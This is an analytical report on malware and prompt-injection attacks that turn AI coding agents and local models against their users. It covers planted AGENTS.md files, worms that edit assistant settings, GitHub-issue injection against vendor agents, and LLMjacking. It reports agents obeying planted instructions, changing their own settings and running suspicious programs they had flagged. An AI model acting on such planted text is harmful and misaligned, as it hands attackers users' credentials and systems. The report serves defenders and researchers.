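Wiz's explanation is that AI gave the attacker flexibility and novelty, and perhaps a way to evade detection, but with less consistency. Like an ordinary search, an AI search needs a disk it can read, but it also needs a working assistant, a paid account, and a model that complies with the request and interprets it sensibly.

There is good evidence for this drawback, since each of these conditions failed for many victims. McCarty also ran the instructions himself and found them "not very effective", with results that varied between assistants. He told Okta that the assistants sometimes ignored their own safeguards, so defenders couldn't rely on them to refuse either.

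There is less evidence that the attackers benefited from using the assistants. The assistants found some valid keys, but these may well have been in places an ordinary script would have checked. It is also unclear whether the AI search helped the malware avoid detection. A member of the public raised the alarm just under two hours after the first poisoned release, and the rest of the malware was ordinary code that a scanner could be updated to recognize.

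Still, the attacker had little to lose. The assistants' failures didn't interfere with the main theft, and the victims paid for the computing. Okta describes such agents as unpredictable but reliable enough at scale, which seems fair if "enough" means useful enough to justify a few extra lines of code.

A more capable assistant would still have needed a valid login and been confined to its folder. The failure it was most likely to avoid was searching only Nx's own folder, because it might have understood that the request was meant to cover the whole disk. But it might also have recognized that the request was malicious.

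### Later malware of the same kind

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five families of AI-enabled malware. Only one, QUIETVAULT, calls AI assistants on the victim's machine. It is written in JavaScript, steals GitHub and npm tokens, and publishes what it finds in a public GitHub repository. All of this matches the Nx malware, so QUIETVAULT is probably Google's name for it.

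The clearest later case came in February 2026, when an attacker tampered with a VS Code add-on for Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, and published two malicious versions on the OpenVSX marketplace. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* dates them to February 27 and 28 and lists five targeted assistants, including Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, whereas the Nx malware had targeted three.

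The Trivy attacker apparently delegated more of the work to the assistants. Van der Zee and Burckhardt report in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX* that the added code ran the assistants in highly permissive modes to inspect the system, and potentially to create a GitHub repository with the results. In the Nx attack, ordinary code uploaded the results. Handing that step to the assistant leaves less code that a scanner could flag, but it also gives the assistant another chance to refuse or make a mistake.

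This attacker also refined the malware in a second version, according to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious software. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, mentions only the first version and advises users to remove it immediately. OpenVSX withdrew both versions on February 28. There seems to be no published count of victims or stolen secrets, so the attack's success can't be compared with that of the Nx attack.

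Other recent malware uses AI, but not the victim's AI tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) examines PROMPTSPY, which takes control of Android phones. The malware uses a key supplied by the attacker to send a description of the screen to Google's Gemini service, which returns instructions on where to tap. The same report warns that intruders could use an organization's internal models to find and remove sensitive data at scale, though it presents this as a possibility rather than something Google had seen.

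Google's September report describes an attack that yielded far more than the Nx assistants did. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and assembled a group of agents there from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours and handled technical problems without a human operator. But SiliconANGLE doesn't say the chatbot was the victim's, so the attacker may have brought their own.

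Criminals have also started to steal access to assistants. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a group that uses malware to collect logins for AI tools, then sells them to other criminals. The malware also alters files in coding assistants' folders. That October, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reported on malware that steals the keys and tokens of several popular assistants, including Claude and Gemini. An attacker with a stolen key can use the model from another computer, where the victim's folder limits no longer apply.

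## Planted text that redirects coding and security agents

The Nx attacker had to get a program onto each victim's computer to call an assistant there. Other attackers have tried using only text, placed where an agent would read it and act on it.

Coding agents are vulnerable to planted text because their makers designed them to follow instructions in files. A programmer can write rules for a project, such as always running the tests before finishing, in an instruction file in the project's folder, and the agent loads that file whenever it starts work there. OpenAI's Codex and several other agents look for a file named AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). The agent treats the file's contents much like a request from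 its user. Nothing in the file proves who wrote it, so anyone who can write to the folder can give the agent instructions.

Settings files, unlike instruction files, can name programs to start with every session, and the software around the model launches those programs without the model's involvement. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, points out that an instruction file can't run anything by itself. The model has to act on it, and the resulting command may still need approval, so a planted instruction can fail where a planted setting would work. Attackers can also plant instructions in bug reports and documentation, which agents should treat only as information.

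A redirected agent may work out steps that the attacker didn't specify, or use its permissions to reach accounts or data that the attacker couldn't. Or it may only give the attacker a place to run their own program, in which case the model's intelligence makes little difference once it has followed the planted text.

### An instruction file in a downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes an attack the company caught on a customer's computer. Its monitoring software stopped a coding agent that was about to install a malicious npm package, before any of the package's code ran. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's downloads folder, and nobody knows how the file got there. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, and its author had aimed it at Codex.

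The package came from a criminal campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, and npm has since removed the package. Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) adds that the campaign delivers malware to Windows computers, although the planted file relied on a macOS feature. It is therefore unclear how much harm the package would have done on this customer's machine if the agent had installed it.

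Forever suspects that the planted file came from a website. A website can make a browser save a file without a click from the user, and can choose the file's name and contents. This stopped being very dangerous once operating systems began asking for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't ask before an agent reads a text file. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a notification, while Brave asked first. The test confirms that a website can deliver a file this way, but not that the attacker did so. The attack also needs someone to start an agent in the downloads folder, which people apparently do to tidy it up or to work on a file they just downloaded.

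Forever then ran the attacker's file, unaltered, in an isolated virtual machine. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Codex follows an instruction file only in a trusted folder, but the downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The file also led Codex to change its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later session in any project would have run the attacker's command.

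For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a separate file with a different aim. It contained instructions to send the agent's traffic through a server they controlled, which would have given them the user's login token. Claude followed the instructions about half the time. The researchers described it as much harder to fool than Codex, and it often refused changes that looked wrong.

The 90% and 50% figures shouldn't be used to rank the two products, because the files and requests were different. One file was a criminal's finished work, while the other came from researchers who could presumably keep revising it until it worked.

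In the Codex attack, the attacker gained the ability to run code and keep running it. The attack required little intelligence from the model, because the file spelled out what to do and any current coding agent can install a package. The attacker's expected gain therefore depended almost entirely on access and on whether the model followed the instructions. The Claude test was a theft of permissions, because the token would have let the researchers use the victim's account from elsewhere.

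It is hard to say how many people are exposed. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside their downloads folder. But in its executive summary, it says that half of the companies it measured had employees running these assistants, and doesn't mention the folder. Either way, the figure seems to be a share of companies, so a single employee might be enough to include a large firm. David could not check the numbers, and Cornelißen warns that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes its report partly an advertisement.

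Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes further evidence that agents inside real companies act on text from the web. Researchers collected 8,265 files that websites publish for AI agents to read. They found that 120 of the files, each on a different site, referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered, presumably through carelessness. The researchers registered a handful of the names and posted packages that would contact their server when a machine ran them. A Fortune 500 company's machine did so within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. The researchers traced the installations to coding agents, including Claude and Codex. Nobody had planted a malicious instruction, and the agents may have been doing what their users asked in good faith, but an attacker who registered the names first could have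 exploited the same behavior.

A vendor could make its agent ignore instruction files in the downloads folder, or ask the user again when one appears in a folder that had none before. It could also require a person's approval before the agent changes its own settings. Forever therefore goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. It is more convincing when it says that the design assumes a trusted folder will stay as the user left it, which doesn't hold for the downloads folder.

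### A worm that edits assistants' settings

Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through poisoned packages on npm, PyPI and elsewhere. It steals passwords and tokens, and uses the stolen GitHub tokens to reach other projects. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) reports that the worm also searches the developer's computer for the settings of AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex.

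Claude Code and Gemini CLI let users set commands to run at the start of each session. The worm adds a command that starts its own program, so it runs whenever the user opens a session. It leaves the user's existing commands in place, so the assistant keeps working normally.

Malware has long added itself to the list of programs that a computer runs at startup, and the worm does much the same with the assistant's software. That software launches the program without any input from the model, so the model can't refuse, and a more capable model would neither help nor hinder the attacker. The attacker has gained a dependable place to run code by taking over part of the product that surrounds the model, so it is debatable whether this counts as hijacking a model.

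Other assistants read their standing instructions as text, so for those the worm writes a request that the model start the same program without telling the user. This version works only if the model complies. Tenable writes that a model will act on such files without prompting the user, but it gives no success rate, and Vaughan's point about approvals suggests that the request would sometimes fail. The two versions look alike in a list of altered files, but a refusal by the model could stop only the one written as text.

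A worm already running on a computer can execute code without the assistant, but the assistant helps it persist and avoid detection. NVIDIA's red team planted an instruction file for Codex through a compromised package, and NVIDIA acknowledged that an attacker in that position already has a form of code execution. Security teams inspect packages, but few people review the settings file where the malicious change ends up, and the altered file has the same structure as a harmless one. Deleting the package would not undo the change. The worm's operators also disguised their control server as an Anthropic address, so its traffic could pass for ordinary use of Claude.

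Tenable found that the worm also carries material that can make defenders' AI-based scanners refuse to analyze it. If the security team's software records a refusal as "nothing found", the worm passes the scan. Tenable advises treating a refusal as a warning and sending the file for another kind of check. It also recommends that companies review changes to AI assistants' settings as carefully as changes to code.

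Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for a code editor that used settings in the same way as Mini Shai-Hulud. The file was distributed in a folder labeled as a coding challenge. Opening the folder caused more code to be downloaded and run in memory, as in a classic fileless attack. The security engines on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, missed the file for several days after it was first submitted. VirusTotal's Code Insight tool did flag it, based on what the settings would do. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a group it was already tracking.

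Tenable's account shows that attackers now consider these files worth altering. Tenable doesn't say how many computers Mini Shai-Hulud infected or how often its program started through an assistant, so we can't tell from the account how much the attackers gained by altering the files.

### One public issue and three vendors' repositories

Many software projects on GitHub now run an agent automatically when someone opens an issue, which is usually a bug report or a request. The agent may label the issue, look for duplicates or propose a fix. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public project, and the agent that reads it may hold keys that allow changes to the project's code. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

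At the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks he had made on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the agents ran with their default configurations, so a customer's careless setup could not explain the failures. Each attack could start from one public issue opened by an account with no special privileges.

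At Anthropic, the planted text caused code to run on the machine hosting the automation, and Meged could steal credentials for both GitHub and Anthropic's own service. Meged found three flaws in succession, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the previous one. At one point Anthropic removed the agent's ability to run commands, but Meged still got secrets out through actions that the software approved automatically because they only read data.

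A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI let programs it started access secrets that it was supposed to hide from them. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed how the agent decides what to trust when it runs unsupervised. The flaw affected versions before 0.39.1, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*.

OpenAI's automation ran Codex in two stages that shared a working folder. An attacker could make the first stage leave an instruction file there, which the second, more privileged stage would load as trusted. Security Arsenal (2026) notes that the outcome was milder than at the other two companies because the attacker hijacked the next agent run but did not directly gain the ability to run code on the host. OpenAI separated the stages. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that the company also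 documented AGENTS.md, a file that exists to give agents instructions, as an untrusted input.

Attackers mainly stood to gain permissions, and an outsider could end up with a project's keys. The attacks could start only if the model followed the planted text, but the serious damage came from mistakes in the ordinary software around the model. Witts describes a common pattern in which one part of the product marks something as safe and a later part relies on that mark for a riskier purpose. More capable models might ignore more of the malicious issues, but they would not have corrected the mistaken marks.

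All three companies fixed the flaws that Meged reported, but their fixes don't protect other repositories that use the same design. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in other public repositories, and Underhill passes on a warning that organizations with multi-stage automation like OpenAI's may still be vulnerable. PointGuard AI says there was no confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its results.

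### Attempts against real projects

In June 2026, before Novee's finding, a researcher known as RyotaK disclosed a flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action, the add-on that projects use to run Claude automatically. The add-on checked who was allowed to trigger the agent, but it let bots through on the assumption that an administrator had installed them, according to The Hacker News (2026). In fact, anyone can register a bot. Combined with planted text, the flaw could have given an outsider write access to vulnerable repositories. In the worst case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, an attacker could have inserted malicious code into Anthropic's own repository for the add-on and so reached the projects that use it. Anthropic patched the flaw within four days, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked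 Anthropic's own Claude Code action*.

Microsoft (2026) found another weakness in the same add-on that month. Anthropic had kept secrets away from the commands that Claude ran, but not from the tool it used to read files. An attacker could therefore get the agent to read out the project's Anthropic key. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128.

Microsoft's researchers began the work after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories, so people were already trying this outside the laboratory. Those attempts don't show that any agent was compromised, and some may have come from researchers or pranksters.

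The best candidate for a successful attack is an incident in February 2026 at Cline, another coding assistant. Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, lists the release of version 2.3.0 of Cline's package as a supply-chain attack and connects it to an issue title containing planted instructions for the Claude agent that Cline ran on its repository. If the title did lead to the release, the attacker used the project's own agent to gain permission to publish software in its name, and so reached its users. That would closely resemble the start of the Nx attack, except that a model, rather than an ordinary automated check, acted on the malicious title. But Tenki's summary is secondhand. Confirming the compromise would take evidence from Cline of how the attacker got that permission, and until then the case is better described as probable.

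### Security reviewers turned on their users

Companies increasingly ask agents to check other people's code for security flaws, so the agents may be given material from an attacker. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, published "Friendly Fire", an experiment that exploited this practice. They added a disguised malicious program and misleading documentation to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographical locations, then asked agents to test the library's security. The agents ran the malicious program during their review.

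The researchers tested Claude Code with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. They designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes. They repeated it "numerous times, with success", but published no success rate, so the result can't be compared with Forever's percentages or used to rank the four models by resistance.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 recognized that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway. This is a small piece of evidence against expecting greater capability to solve the problem, because the models had the relevant fact and still misjudged its importance. A human reviewer who found an unexplained program in a library would probably want to know where it came from before running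 it.

Cruder planted instructions work less well. Milanov and Khlaaf mention that the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added text telling AI agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code detected the text and stopped, although some other agents did not. But when the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the altered geopy contained any prompt injection, neither found it.

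The experiment depended on the researchers choosing modes in which a second AI system approves commands it considers safe and refers only the rest to a person. AI Now calls its setup "out-of-the-box", meaning that the researchers installed no add-ons and wrote no special settings. Daniel Vaughan's *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026) argues that Codex's default settings would block the attack. The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different modes.

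The disagreement is about whether people will keep the stricter settings. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that they won't, because a large review requires too many approvals, and that people who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. They cite research on how people come to rely on automated systems. Their argument is plausible, and vendors promote the autonomous modes as a way to avoid constant interruptions. But the experiment included no human approvers, so it can't show how many would have let the malicious program through.

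Here, too, the attacker mainly gained the ability to run code with whatever permissions the user had given the agent. The attack depended somewhat more on the model's judgment than the downloads case did on Codex's, because the model had to conclude for itself that running the program would help the review. Once running, the attacker's program could act without the model. The researchers stopped at running code and did not try to gain further privileges or move to other machines.

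Unlike Novee's findings, this attack did not lead to a patch. It fell outside the security disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI, though the researchers informed the companies anyway and offered to help reproduce it. The researchers doubt that any change to the models could remove the weakness. They advise keeping agents that can run code or reach sensitive systems away from all untrusted material. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what people use coding agents for, since most software projects contain code written by strangers. In a policy brief, AI Now goes further and urges governments to reconsider deploying such agents to defend critical infrastructure. The experiment gives a good reason for caution about unattended reviews, but it did not measure how many real flaws the agents would find, which a government would also have to consider.

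Milanov and Khlaaf are also skeptical of sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can access. They point to two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox disclosed in 2026, and warn that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox may find a way out. They did not attempt an escape. Even an imperfect sandbox can limit what an attacker gains, because an attacker who runs code on a reviewer's disposable machine, with no passwords or company files on it, has almost nothing to steal.

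## Small models already installed on computers

Some of the AI searches in the Nx attack failed because the assistant required a paid account and a working login, which an on-device model does not. Browsers and operating systems now come with small models, often without the owner noticing, and researchers have shown that an intruder who already has access to a computer can use them. The two main studies are laboratory demonstrations, and neither reports a criminal doing the same.

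### Why an intruder might prefer a local model

Malware that calls a remote model usually needs an account that the provider can close. Google Threat Intelligence Group found experimental malware called PROMPTFLUX that carried a key for Google's Gemini service and used Gemini to rewrite its own code. Google then disabled the assets behind the malware. The Russian malware LAMEHUG probably relied on stolen tokens, which the model's host could cancel once it learned of the theft.

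Keys also help defenders find the malware. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes how the research group SentinelLABS searched for the patterns of AI providers' keys and found more than 7,000 files that contained them. Most were harmless programs with a key left in them, but some were malware.

A model on the victim's own computer needs no key, and requests to it never cross the network, so a company that monitors connections to AI providers would not see them. The model also comes with software from a trusted vendor such as Google or Microsoft, so security products have little reason to flag it, just as they have little reason to flag PowerShell.

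Defenders may still be able to see the rest of the intrusion. The intruder has to get in somehow, and stolen data usually has to leave over the network. Even when the model is local, the script that calls it must contain or receive a request in ordinary language. SentinelLABS searched for these requests too.

### How many computers have one

Google has offered Gemini Nano, a small model that can process text and images, in Chrome since 2024. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome was downloading the model, a file of about 4 GB, without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reported that the file was on one Mac but at first not on a second, nor on a laptop belonging to the reporter's colleague. When the reporter deleted the file, Chrome downloaded it again within minutes. Google replied that in February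 it had begun giving users a way to turn the model off.

To calculate carbon emissions, Hanff assumed that 500 million devices would receive the file, about 15% of Chrome's users. In August Android Authority reported that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free disk space to download the model, which rules out some older or fuller computers. An intruder therefore can't be sure of finding the model on any particular machine.

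Like Chrome, Microsoft's Edge browser now offers a built-in model. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* describes a local model that Windows programs can use on Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers with dedicated AI chips. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, reported on an early malware prototype from the security company Dreadnode that was limited to those PCs and high-end workstations.

### Malware that has its code written on arrival

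The Oak Ridge demonstration of October 2025 used Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from Google that the victim had chosen to install. Oesch and colleagues imagined an attacker who had access to a user's account and wanted to avoid both known malware and the Windows tools that defenders watch.

Their script described the functions it needed but contained none of the malicious code. The model wrote that code while the script was running, and the script checked the code's syntax before using it. The finished program secretly deleted files from a dataset the victim was using to train an AI model. It also set itself to run whenever the computer restarted.

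The model can write the code differently each time, so a signature from one victim's computer may not match the code on the next. But the program still had to delete files and add itself to the startup list, and security software that monitors behavior can detect both.

The attacker's main difficulty was having to use whatever model the victim had installed, since models differ in what they refuse. Gemma 3 readily wrote a function to list the files in a folder, which any administrator might want, but refused an openly malicious request to exploit a known software flaw for spying. The researchers eventually overcame the refusal, but they warn that what works on one model may fail on another.

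An attacker could include ordinary malicious code as a fallback in case the model refused, but the file would then again contain something a scanner could recognize, which would remove much of the advantage. Refusals would be less of a problem if the owner had installed a model without safety training, as some people do for creative writing or research. Oesch and colleagues call their work preliminary and give no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

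A model that comes with a browser removes some of this uncertainty. Chrome supplies the same model to many people, so an attacker could learn in advance what it refuses and where it makes mistakes.

### What Gemini Nano could find

In November 2026, William Fleshman of the US Army Cyber Institute and Joseph Lucas of NVIDIA tested this case in *Living off the Local Model*. They assumed that an intruder had got into a computer, perhaps through phishing, and had an ordinary user's permissions. A script passed requests to Gemini Nano and carried out the tool calls the model wrote. Apart from the script, the intruder used only software already on the computer.

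The researchers first had the model search for credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) in 500 source-code files. Half of the files contained real secrets, and the rest contained decoys, such as placeholder values that look like passwords. The model flagged 93% of the files with secrets (a recall of 0.93), but about one in three of the files it flagged was a false alarm (a precision of 0.65). When the researchers replaced the decoys with ordinary library code, precision rose to 0.90 and recall stayed the same.

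Fleshman and Lucas consider the second result more realistic, because a real computer holds far more ordinary files than decoys. But it also holds far more ordinary files than files with secrets. If half the files in the second test contained secrets, as in the first, a precision of 0.90 means the model wrongly flagged about one ordinary file in ten. If a disk had 10,000 files and 50 of them contained secrets, a model with the same error rates would find about 46 of the 50 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision below 0.05.

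Such a search would still save the intruder from opening nine files out of ten, but it would be fairly slow. The model took about 1.4 seconds per request on the laptop's graphics chip, so searching 10,000 short files would take almost four hours there and more than ten on the main processor. An ordinary script that looks for the usual formats of passwords and keys would also narrow the list, probably much faster. Fleshman and Lucas didn't compare the two, so, as with the Nx attack, it is unclear how much the AI model adds to a conventional search.

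The model was also good at recognizing whether an email contained any personal data. On emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.92. It scored only 0.74 at picking out more sensitive details such as financial data and government ID numbers. The researchers took the correct answers from a specialized AI detector, so these scores partly measure how well two models agree. In an image recognition test, Gemini Nano identified 98% of pictures correctly, though they came from ten categories that are easy to tell apart.

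An agent also has to write valid tool calls. Gemini Nano responded correctly to 86% of 840 items from a public benchmark. It did best when one of the available tools suited the request, with scores of 90% and 92%. When no tool suited it, the model should have made no call, but in a quarter of those cases it invented a plausible-looking one.

### Who supplied the plan

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these abilities in a simulated operation. The model had to read a password from a picture of a desk, open an encrypted archive with it, and look through the five files inside. One file held a private key, which works like a password for logging in to other computers, and the model had to copy that file to another folder. The researchers had generated the picture, and the operation ended before the key left the computer.

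When the researchers gave the model only the open-ended goal of recovering credentials, it succeeded in 60% of trials. It generally carried out individual steps correctly but ordered them badly. In some trials it repeated actions unnecessarily, or found a credential but failed to identify it as one to copy. The researchers then gave it a numbered plan, and their script kept a checklist of completed steps. With this help, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials, or 82%.

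Seven of the nine failures began with the model misreading the password. It eventually got the password right in all seven, but by then it had used up too many of the steps the researchers allowed. In the other two, it found the key and then copied the wrong file. The 82% success rate therefore partly reflects the limit on steps. It also depended on the model being able to retry after mistakes. The operation took nine tool calls if the model read every file and made no mistakes. If each call worked 90% of the time, all nine would succeed in only 39% of trials.

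Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model is unreliable at planning but can reliably carry out somebody else's plan. Calling it reliable seems a little generous for a success rate of 82%, but the distinction is useful. The plan specified that an archive was worth opening and where its password was. A human intruder would have had to find out both by exploring the computer, which takes much of the skill in a real intrusion.

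Even the open goal came with hints about the solution, because the script offered only six tools, including one for taking a picture and one for opening archives. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the plan from that of the checklist, because the researchers added both at once. They don't clearly state how many trials produced the 60%. If there were only 20, some of the difference between 60% and 82% could be luck.

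In this operation, the model contributed less than the phrase "AI agent" might suggest. Unlike PowerShell, Gemini Nano could follow a plain instruction to identify which file held a credential. But this ability didn't matter much here, because private key files normally begin with a standard line of text that an ordinary search can find. The model would be harder to replace with a short script if the task were to read a password from a picture.

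The model gave the intruder no extra access either. It couldn't open files by itself, so the script opened them with permissions the intruder already had. Any gain would come from the work the model completed, which the study measured on one laptop, in a scenario the researchers had designed to be solvable. A real disk might hold thousands of irrelevant files, and there might be no password in view of the camera. Fleshman and Lucas expect the model to make fewer errors over time, since Google has good reason to make it better at reading and acting on web pages.

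### Google's response

Chrome normally requires the user to act before a website can start the first download of the model. Fleshman and Lucas found that an intruder's code could get past this check. They reported the problem to Google on November 10, 2026, and Google marked it "Won't Fix".

The decision follows from a general policy. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, published by the open-source project behind Chrome, says that an attacker's code running under your account "can do anything you can do". It can read your files, change your settings and alter the browser. The developers therefore place such attacks outside Chrome's threat model, the set of dangers they try to protect against. Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* says that reports of local attacks don't qualify for rewards from the Edge team either.

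This is a good argument for access to data. An intruder who can already read the user's documents doesn't need Gemini Nano to open them, and a barrier inside Chrome can't be very secure against someone who can modify Chrome. Google would also be making promises it couldn't keep if it treated every such report as a security flaw.

It is a weaker argument for leaving the model easy to misuse. An obstacle that a determined intruder could overcome may still stop a careless one or make the intrusion easier to detect. Google added such an obstacle in 2025, when it restricted one of Chrome's debugging features because malware had been using it to steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. It did so even though that malware was also running on the victim's computer. Fleshman and Lucas worry that the current policy makes Chrome more attractive to intruders, since Google may leave reported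 problems unfixed.

They suggest some changes that wouldn't require a new threat model. Chrome could report to a company's administrators which websites use the model and how often. It could also alert the user when the model is running, as browsers already do for the camera and microphone. The alert would help less if the intruder ran Chrome without a visible window, so the reports to administrators seem more valuable.

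Google doesn't rely on refusals to protect Gemini Nano. Chromium states that Chrome's AI features have guardrails but that these are not a security boundary. Fleshman and Lucas report planning mistakes and misread images but no refusals. Oesch and colleagues suggest that a tendency to refuse can serve as a defense. That may still be right for some models, but Fleshman and Lucas's study provides no evidence that it would stop an intruder from using Gemini Nano.

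### The cost of turning it off

Google's policy leaves the decision to whoever manages the computer. Fleshman and Lucas tested four settings that companies can impose on Chrome, and two of them blocked the model completely. One makes the model unavailable to all web pages, and the other stops Chrome from downloading it and deletes any existing copy. The other two settings restrict Chrome's debugging tools and gave only partial protection. None of the four is on by default. Microsoft offers a policy for Edge that also stops the browser from downloading a local model.

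The US Defense Department's security guide for Chrome on Windows already requires administrators to prevent the download. Tenable lists the rule as *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled*. STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025) shows that the rule was in place by May 15, 2025, several months before the Oak Ridge demonstration, so the department did not adopt it in response to that attack.

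Other organizations may find the decision harder. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* lists summarizing web pages, helping users write, organizing tabs and warning about scams among the local model's possible uses. Companies that have built web applications on the local model would lose those too. Some of Chrome's AI features run elsewhere and would still work without the local model.

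The scam warnings are the most awkward loss because phishing is one way Fleshman and Lucas's intruder might have entered the computer. A company that disables the model gives up some protection against a break-in to limit what an intruder can do afterwards. In a statement to Engadget, Google called scam detection an important security capability but didn't say how many scams it catches. For a company that already has good phishing filters and no use for the other features, turning the model off seems sensible. Fleshman and Lucas advise anyone who doesn't need the model to turn it off, and everyone else to treat it with the same caution as PowerShell.

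Turning the model off isn't a complete defense. Both policies worked in the researchers' tests, where the intruder had no administrator rights. But the Chromium project warns that company policies are not by default a security boundary against a local user, except on ChromeOS, so Google might not treat a bypass as a security flaw. An intruder could also bring their own small model, although moving a several-gigabyte file onto the computer would be easier to notice.

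### Signs that somebody is using it

A company that keeps the model has to look for misuse on the computer itself. Fleshman and Lucas propose three signals. The first is a scripting tool starting Chrome, which a person normally opens from an icon or menu. The second is a connection between Chrome and that tool on the same machine. The third is model files appearing in a Chrome profile that never downloaded them. Fleshman and Lucas haven't checked these signals against logs from a working company.

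False alarms are likely to be the main problem. Software developers often start Chrome from a script to test websites, so the first signal might appear many times a day on their computers. As with PowerShell, a record of normal activity on each machine would help defenders identify unusual cases.

Existing security software may also catch some of what the script does. Windows Defender flagged a version that could take screenshots and move the mouse, because it resembled a known attack kit, but did not flag the smaller script that the researchers used in their simulated operation. An intruder who only wants to sort through documents would produce still less evidence, mainly file reads and requests to the model. Backup and search programs also read many files, so a defender would probably need to connect the intruder's file reads with the unusual way Chrome had started.

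## Exposed model services and stolen keys

An intruder has to get into a laptop before using the small model on it. In LLMjacking, the attacker skips that step by using an exposed server or a stolen key. In most of the public cases, the attacker wanted the model and had no particular interest in its owner.

### What the attacker gets and who pays

The owner of a self-hosted model pays for hardware and processing time, and the holder of a commercial account pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. An attacker who sends requests through someone else's server or key shifts those costs to the victim. Poireault notes that the attacker also gains anonymity and avoids account bans. If the provider detects abuse, its records lead to the victim's account, which it will suspend.

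Victims can face very large bills. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials and victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, puts the highest losses at $1 million. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 a day, enough to reach $1 million in under ten days. These are probably among the worst cases, because they come from Google's incident responders at Mandiant, and few companies would call Mandiant about a small bill.

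A single automated intrusion is unlikely to cost $100,000 a day, which would pay for five million steps at two cents each. The attackers behind such bills were more likely reselling access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* lists proxy services, which pass other people's requests through the victim's account, among the uses of stolen access.

No provider charges the owner of a self-hosted model for each request, so the owner may never receive such a bill and may notice only a slow machine. The security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, in more than 130 countries. Some are presumably of little use to an attacker because they run very small models or are decoys.

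### Two separate victims

LLMjacking fits the comparison with living off the land less well than the other routes. An intruder who uses PowerShell finds the tool and the data on the same system. In LLMjacking, one victim usually owns the model and another suffers the intrusion. The company under attack can't see the requests to the model, so its security team may find that the intrusion looks like any other automated attack. The model's owner could read the requests, but may have lost only computing time.

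An exposed model with no tools attached therefore gives an attacker almost no access to other systems, and the risk to the owner's files doesn't change. The model's output is worth roughly what the attacker would otherwise spend to get the same output from a paid service or a model they run themselves.

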